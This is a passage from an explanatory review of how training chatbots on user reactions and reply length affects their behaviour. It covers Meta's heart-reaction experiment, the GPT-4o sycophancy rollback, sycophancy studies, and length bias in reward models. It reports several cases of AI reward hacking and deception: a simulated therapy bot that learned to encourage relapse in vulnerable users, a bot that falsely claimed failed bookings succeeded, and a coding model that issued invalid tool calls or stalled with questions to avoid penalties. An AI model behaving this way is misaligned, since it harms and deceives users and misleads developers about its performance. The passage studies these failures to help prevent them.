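| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

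The larger gain is statistically solid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The smaller one is much less certain, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, so they would be too narrow if a few users left many of the hearts. In absolute terms, the aggressive version earned about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Under either version, more than 99,800 of every 100,000 replies got no heart, and the metric can't show whether the people who read those replies were happier.

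Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the gaps between scores are more informative. If the average gap is typical of individual pairs, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time against the moderate version and about 56% of the time against the aggressive one.

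Both versions were slightly less safe. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the heart score penalizes valid refusals. The researchers tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward. They considered the moderate version a healthy balance, but that judgment depends on how much a heart is worth compared with a more helpful or safer reply, which the experiment couldn't determine.

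### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version said "bye" four times as often as the baseline. In one example, a reply that scored highly for hearts answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

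The researchers found the cause in the training data. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Suppose a user thanks the assistant for a good recipe, the assistant says goodbye, and the user puts a heart on that last message. The heart may be for the recipe, but the reward model learns from it as a heart for the goodbye.

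This mistake does little harm while the reward model is only predicting hearts, because goodbyes really do tend to follow pleasant conversations. But a policy trained to maximize the predicted hearts can hack the reward by saying goodbye even when the conversation wasn't pleasant.

The goodbyes explain very little of the gain in hearts, however. If a message with "bye" still attracted twice as many hearts as average, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, and tone is the most likely cause. After training, the replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Unnecessary goodbyes are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell when extra warmth stops helping users and only attracts more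 hearts. Han and colleagues checked tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples, which they admit could miss subtler changes.

Their remedy was to try several weights and avoid the highest. For future work, they suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness. A weighted mix lets a policy make up for lost helpfulness by gaining hearts, which a minimum helpfulness score would prevent. A goodbye should still pass when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello.

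### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users.

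Besides the reward based on thumbs ratings, OpenAI's update included work on memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift. The update therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs buttons.

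Changes to the reward that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below an honest one, the thumbs signal gives the flattering reply an extra 0.2, and some other change gives it another 0.2. With either change alone, the flattering reply still scores 0.1 below the honest one, and by the formula from the first section with $\beta$ at 0.1, training would cut its odds to about 0.37 times their old value. With both changes, it scores 0.1 above the honest reply, and training would multiply its odds by about 2.7. A team that tested the changes separately would miss this increase, because flattery would become less common in each test.

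OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, including its automated evaluations and a small A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI says such tests use metrics like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. The A/B test therefore partly measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, which made it a poor way to discover that the model was too sycophantic. The reward models in the previous section had a similar problem when training and testing used the same kind of judgment.

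Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Their testing hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, though, and the company's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the worst behavior because the change needed no retraining. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

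OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy before deployment, considering an optional early testing phase, and blocking a launch over concerns about behavior even when the A/B results were good.

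OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs up may be harder to learn from, since a user can give one because the advice was good or because it was pleasant to hear.

### What users approve of

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that measured how strongly people prefer to be told they are right. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

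Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. After the live conversation, those who had talked to the endorsing model were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Using these quality ratings as a training reward would therefore favor the model that left people less willing to reconcile.

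In the live experiment, one model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). There was no neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to condemnation, but they might not prefer flattery to balanced advice as strongly. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the support may have been deserved.

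The other two experiments partly answer this second objection. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where members of an online forum had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, yet they still rated the replies that endorsed them higher. This preference for agreement is clearer than the slight one in paid raters' data.

The best evidence on actual thumbs, rather than survey ratings, comes from Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to believe false things about the world, hand their moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions for them. An example is a user who repeatedly asks what to text a romantic partner and sends the assistant's wording unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk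 of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analyzed.

Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were still above average if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average if users had made judgments or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values. Conversations in this last group often included expressions of regret.

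This suggests that thumbs ratings can record harms that users notice, such as sending a message they regret, but are much worse at recording ones they don't. For example, someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

The study can't show that the risky behavior caused the approval. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who confide in an assistant may rate more generously.

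User approval doesn't automatically carry over into a trained reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favored disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies should rise as it chose from more replies. The share neither rose nor fell substantially, so this reward model didn't show the strong preference that raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it provided little protection either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies for disempowerment was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed small effects.

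### When a few users reward harmful replies

Rewarding a chatbot based on reactions could also cause a problem that affects only a few people. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as using drugs again. Most approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

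The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on this feedback with KTO, a method that makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. Like training on hearts, KTO needs no paired comparisons. They repeated the cycle several times, each time collecting new conversations with the latest version of the model and feedback on its replies. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

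The model could tell the two groups apart because its input included a description of the user. The highest reward came from encouraging the vulnerable 2% of users and giving sound advice to the other 98%, since treating everyone the same way would have lost one group's approval. At first the descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result also held when the researchers removed that hint.

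In another setting, the weakness affected every user. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The same thing could happen with a real thumbs button if the product asks for a rating before the user can check the result.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and start talking users out of it, for example by raising doubts about the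 weather at their destination.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect this behavior. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't include the kinds of users who triggered the behavior.

The models were small, and the researchers wrote the rules that decided what the simulated users liked. They acknowledge that some of this feedback is unrealistic. Later work with real people supports parts of these findings. The Claude ratings suggest that users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them, and Meta's live test showed that a model trained on reactions can learn to exploit them. But neither study checked whether a model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently. Meta's figures for "bye" cover all users together, so a habit limited to 2% of users would be hard to see, since it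 would affect only about 2% of messages if those users wrote as much as everyone else. Researchers have therefore produced this kind of targeted manipulation in simulation, but developers would have to look for it specifically to know whether it happens in a product.

### Learning from what users do next

Users also reveal their opinions through their next message or action, without pressing a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations, one from Chatbot Arena and the other, WildChat, from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. It counted praise, complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, though very little of it was praise.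 That share is far higher than in the analysis of ChatGPT conversations described earlier.

A simple way to use these messages is to reinforce the replies that users praised and discourage the ones they complained about, but praise was a poor guide to quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and in the Arena data many were jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safety training. Those users were praising the model for doing something it was supposed to refuse. The feedback was also hard to detect. On conversations that the researchers had fully labeled by hand, their automatic detector correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither.

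Training on praise and complaints gave mixed results. With the Arena data, the score of a small model called Mistral rose from 3.1 to 3.9 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions. The score of another small model, Vicuna, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users.

Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of the complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, the original request, the failed reply and the user's complaint, and asked it to write a better reply. For comparison, it also answered the same requests without seeing the complaints. They trained the small models on one set of replies or the other. The models trained on replies written with the complaints scored higher on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons, but lower on WildBench in all four. One explanation they suggest is that WildBench requests are already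 clear, and a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

A user's next action can be a better signal when the user can see whether the work succeeded. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is easier to simulate than the programmer, and that training with real users removes the need to guess how a person would respond. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

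Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated the reward. To read a file or run a command, the model must issue a tool call in the correct form. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward again.

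Meta's model learned to ask fewer questions and Cursor's learned to ask too many, in both cases because of what the reward counted. Neither result is strong evidence of how many questions users want.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish a task will notice when a model fails them. Each hack then works like a bug report. The argument is good for code, which users can run, but weaker for advice about a quarrel or an illness, where a user may be satisfied for months before learning that the advice was bad, if they ever do.

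### Giving reactions a smaller role

Meta relied on reactions much less in its later work on chat characters than in its experiment with hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict several signals, including hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward instead.

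In the end, the team kept only the predictions for thumbs up and continued conversation, and used them to help choose training examples through rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several replies to a real prompt, a scoring system selects the best, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. This gives user signals some influence without making them a reward that the model is optimized for throughout reinforcement learning. The team considers it an open question how to use the signals well in that later stage.

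They also filtered the annotators' comparisons by how much the two replies differed in length or number of emojis, to remove some misleading cues. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs is less likely to learn that longer replies or more emojis are better in themselves. A similar filter on the heart data might have reduced the reward for goodbyes, but only if the developer already knew to look for them.

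Hearts favored replies that ended a conversation, while a prediction of whether the user will continue favors replies that prolong it. That prediction might give a high score to a character that asks an interesting question, but also to one that makes the user feel guilty for leaving. Combining the two signals could offset some of these errors, though both can still reward a reply that is pleasant but wrong.

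In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in its measure of how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in its measure of how deeply they engaged. The tests don't isolate the effect of thumbs or continued conversations, because the team was also changing the annotators' data and other parts of the training. They show that the method met Nie and colleagues' goal of increasing engagement, but a week of usage data can't show whether people benefited from spending more time talking to the characters.

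## Reply length

A developer can train a model to give longer or shorter replies, a product can cap the number of tokens in a reply (the reply budget), and a user can ask for a short answer. A reply that reaches its budget is cut off, even mid-sentence, whereas a model asked for a short answer can choose what to omit. The length of a reply also affects how much the reader notices and believes.

### Why training made replies longer

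Longer replies often contain more useful information, so raters have some reason to prefer them. But *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short. A reward model trained on judgments like these can develop length bias, scoring replies partly by length instead of quality.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length. They trained small Llama models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and conversations in which a language model had written both the better and the worse reply (RLCD). Replies became longer with all three. To test whether the replies had also improved, they sorted them by length into 20-token bands and compared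 the rewards before and after training within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

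On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer replies, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% estimate is shaky because few replies from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15%, which is still small.

The last row of the table comes from a reward that ignored content completely. It was

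$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A reply of exactly that length scores 1, and the score falls as the reply gets shorter or longer. Models trained this way won about as often as models trained with a real reward model.

The judges were language models imitating human raters, and any preference they had for length can explain only part of the result. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight replies at a time from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest. These replies averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while those from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

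The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides a preference for longer replies. When its training data was balanced by length to correct this, its accuracy at predicting which reply people had chosen fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The balanced reward models for Stack and RLCD did better, at 62% and 73%.

### When developers overcorrect

Developers have since worked to remove length bias, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem came with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a model had padded to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

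All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa favored padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalized padding so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Someone who trains a chatbot today therefore has to measure whether the reward model favors long or short replies, instead of assuming it favors long ones.

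Fein and colleagues also developed a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each reply internally as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every reply:

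$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

In the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new math problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach didn't work for sycophancy. The researchers couldn't make a reward model agree less with mistaken users without also making it agree less with correct ones or causing other trade-offs.

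A more common remedy is to charge the policy for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this with the reward

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained using RLHF with a length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. With $\lambda = 4$, a 300-token reply loses 12 points and a 100-token reply loses 4. The model was trained four times at each of three settings, with $\lambda$ equal to 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened replies, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Confidence and accuracy didn't change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change, rather than RLHF in general. The penalty didn't change scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which suggests that it mostly affected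 how the model answered rather than its knowledge.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When one shortcut is removed, training still favors high scores, so the policy learns another shortcut that the reward model still scores highly. Confidence is a plausible substitute here. The reward model in this experiment was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, all of which scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Under a length penalty, deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but" both shortens the reply and raises the reward model's score.

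Developers could easily miss a failed repair to a reward model because they usually check the model on a fixed collection of replies, while a policy trained against it will write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the fixed collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the replies worse. They looked at 30 published repair methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell. They recommend optimizing policies against the repaired reward, then measuring the replies for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

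### Taking length out of the votes

Length also distorts comparisons between models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and a model could climb the ranking by writing longer, more heavily formatted replies. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, developed a correction called style control, described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, with one strength per AI model. Style control adds terms for the visible differences between the two replies:

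$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma^{\top} z)\big)}.$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. The regression estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it excludes whatever the style terms explain.

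The difference in length is relative. For replies of $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B},$$

so 520 tokens against 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, even though the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
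| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears when the regression includes length, because replies with many lists also tend to be long. A length coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit on the rescaled measure multiplies the odds of winning by $\exp(0.249)$, or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the one with the longer reply would then win about 56% of the time. That is slightly more than the 55% preference that grew to 88% in the first section's example.

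Style control lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But the votes come from ordinary use, and nobody randomly assigned the reply lengths. If a model writes more because it explains its reasoning, and the explanation improves the answer, style control may attribute some of that improvement to length rather than to the model. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that settling it would require randomized trials.

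The site later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Scale AI adjusts its ranking for length, formatting and the time a reply takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). The right correction can differ between products, however. In August 2025 the Arena team noticed that style affected votes on search assistants differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the uncorrected method for the search ranking while it studied why (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

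Style control corrects the ranking but doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on raw votes can still learn to favor length. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the same kind of votes to test reward models. It collects Arena comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted reply, so a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do badly.

### When the reply budget runs out

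A limit on reply length can change a deployed model's answers without any training. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this in a common chat situation, where a user doubts an answer without giving a reason. The model answered a four-option question, then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a free reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens. When it finished or ran out of tokens, Lee added "Final answer:" and recorded which option the model now assigned the highest probability.

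Sycophancy tests usually count how often a model abandons a right answer under this kind of pressure. Lee also counted how often it corrected a wrong one. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model got right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrected, and $k$ the share of right answers it abandoned. The challenge then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with room for 1,024 tokens, this gives

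$$0.295 \times 0.431 - 0.705 \times 0.126 = +0.038.$$

Out of 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 127 answers and spoiled about 89, a gain of 38. With 96 tokens, the result was

$$0.298 \times 0.218 - 0.702 \times 0.130 = -0.026,$$

or about 65 corrected and 91 spoiled. The model abandoned right answers about equally often in both cases. The shorter budget did its damage by halving the number of mistakes the model repaired.

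Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives a break-even accuracy,

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

A challenge helps if the model's initial accuracy is below $a^*$ and hurts if it is above. Qwen3-8B's initial accuracy is about 70%, and its $a^*$ is 77% with long replies and 63% with short ones, so a challenge helps when replies are long and hurts when they are short. The rule also implies that the same tendency to reconsider can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, where more of the initial answers are right and could be changed to wrong ones.

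The table gives all of Lee's comparisons between budgets, plus one run with long replies only. ARC is a set of school science questions. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
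| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7* |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | 63% | −2.6* |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 77% | +3.8* |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | 86% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% | +3.9* |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | 62% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | 63% | +2.2 |
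| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

A larger token budget always led to more corrections. It sometimes also led to more abandoned answers, as with Qwen3-4B on MMLU, but the corrections outweighed them. OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed less between budgets, partly because its replies are shorter. Only 31% of them hit the 256-token limit, compared with 83% for Qwen3-4B.

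A test that allows only very short replies can also make a model seem immune to pressure. When OLMo-2 had to name its final option immediately, it never changed an answer. When it could reply in full, it opened 80% of its replies with a concession to the user and abandoned a fifth of its correct answers. A company that tests a chat model with one-word answers would learn little about how it responds to users who doubt it.

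Lee also tested whether correcting wrong answers and caving on right ones come from the same tendency, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Lee trained the probe only on questions the model had got wrong, to predict whether it would change its answer, then applied it to questions the model had got right. With shortened replies, the probe could partly predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for the model's initial confidence. With 1,024 tokens, it added nothing to what initial confidence already predicted. The activations were recorded just before the reply began, so they were the same under both budgets, and the difference must have come from what the model wrote afterwards. When replies are short, the outcome seems to depend on the model's general readiness to change its answer, whereas in longer replies its reasoning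 about the question can determine the outcome.

This could make sycophancy harder to remove in products with tight length limits. In a test without room for reasoning, Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations to make it keep its answers. The strongest adjustment reduced abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. An instruction not to change answers without a reason had no measurable effect with 96-token replies.

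These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop, and cover only multiple-choice questions and one wording of the challenge. Lee also turned off the Qwen models' separate thinking mode. Many current products let a model reason privately before it writes the visible reply, and limiting only that reply might do much less harm. This is an inference from Lee's explanation, in which the harm depends on whether the model can finish its reasoning, not on whether the user sees it.

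Running out of tokens also differs from being asked to be brief. A model told to write two sentences can put its conclusion first. Lee reports no such instruction, so the models in that study presumably wrote as if they had plenty of room. The length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment differs from both because it changed the model's weights. The fall in trivia accuracy there is a good reason to worry about brevity and factual errors, but a product team can't use it to predict the effect of adding "be concise" to a system prompt. To find out, the team would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the instruction. They should count errors per claim as well as per reply, since a shorter reply makes fewer claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong.

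### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Making a reply longer can mislead readers even when the answer stays the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions came from MMLU and a trivia collection, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers.

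The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. With the models' default explanations, people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. In a further experiment with 179 participants, the researchers gave the explanations three different lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

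When an explanation began with a phrase that matched the model's internal confidence, such as an admission that it was unsure, the calibration gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalized this kind of phrase, so a developer who trains with such a reward model may remove wording that helps readers judge answers.

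This experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the finding concerns how people read. It probably applies best when readers can't check the content. A programmer who can run the code, for example, can test it instead of judging it by the length of the explanation.

### Questions hidden in long replies

Long replies can also make it harder for a model to get information from the user. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked an AI about their own health concerns. The researchers wanted the AI to ask about details that patients might not think to mention.

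In the first study, all ten participants answered questions from a version of the AI that asked several before giving an answer, and nine answered questions from a version that gave an answer immediately. Eight preferred to have the questions first. In the second study, the AI wrote longer replies and placed its questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one participant in ten answered them directly. People reported scanning the text for relevant information, and some missed the questions or thought they were rhetorical. One described them as "just questions for me to ask myself".

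Yet when the researchers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, so a satisfaction rating would not have revealed the problem.

The two studies also used different AIs and involved different kinds of health questions, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. Sayres and colleagues attribute it largely to long replies combined with inconsistent placement of the AI's questions. They then tried putting the questions in a consistent place and the answer in a separate column, so that users could get a full answer and still see the question.

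In the last study, 130 people used this design and an ordinary Gemini model in random order. They rated the new design as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Their conversations with it about symptoms were also longer, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. But participants had no clear preference about which AI they would use next time. The researchers changed the model's behavior and the layout together, so the results don't show how much the layout contributed. They also didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision about their health.

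### Do users prefer models that start short?

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence, but from simulated users. A language model plays a person with particular needs, such as a traveler who wants to compare options or one who wants plain language, and talks to the AI under test. Another model then judges whether the AI met the needs the simulated user expressed.

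In the travel tasks, models that wrote shorter first replies passed more often. Across 19 models, the correlation between median first-reply length and pass rate was −0.82. A pass required the simulated traveler to express every critical need on its list and the AI to satisfy them all.

This doesn't prove that users prefer short replies. Some of the critical needs were requests for concise replies, so brevity helped by definition. Only 29.6% of conversations produced a clear pass or fail, because the simulated travelers often didn't mention all their needs. On a broader score that gave credit for each need they did mention, the correlation with length was only 0.15 and could easily be due to chance.

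The effect also depended on the traveler. It was strong for a cautious planner who wanted to decide step by step (−0.84) and weak for a skeptic who wanted comparisons (−0.25, not statistically significant). The first reply came before the traveler had revealed any preferences, so its length is best understood as a sign of how a model usually writes, which may go along with other good habits.

The judge may also have favored models from its own developer. OpenAI's models wrote the five shortest first replies, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, played the travelers and judged the conversations. Deng and colleagues say they can't separate a preference for shorter replies from a preference for OpenAI's models.

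Their health tasks show how an exchange can be too short to serve the user well. One simulated patient was private and short of time, and another was well informed and forthcoming. In matched cases, all 20 models covered fewer of the questions a good consultation should include with the hurried patient than with the forthcoming one, by an average of 7 points. The patients also differed in knowledge and openness, so haste may explain only part of the gap. In one example, the hurried patient asked to focus on what to do next, and GPT-6 Sol did so. The judge gave it full marks for meeting the patient's needs, although it had covered only 27% of the expected questions. It covered 69% with the forthcoming patient, who volunteered more of the same medical history.

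### Choosing a length

Much of the conflict between short and long replies arises because the model uses the same text to work out an answer and to report it. Working out the answer may take many tokens, but the user may need only the result. A product can separate the two by giving the model room to reason and limiting what the user sees. For example, when a user asks "Are you sure?", the model could rework the problem at length and then report in two sentences whether its answer changed and why.

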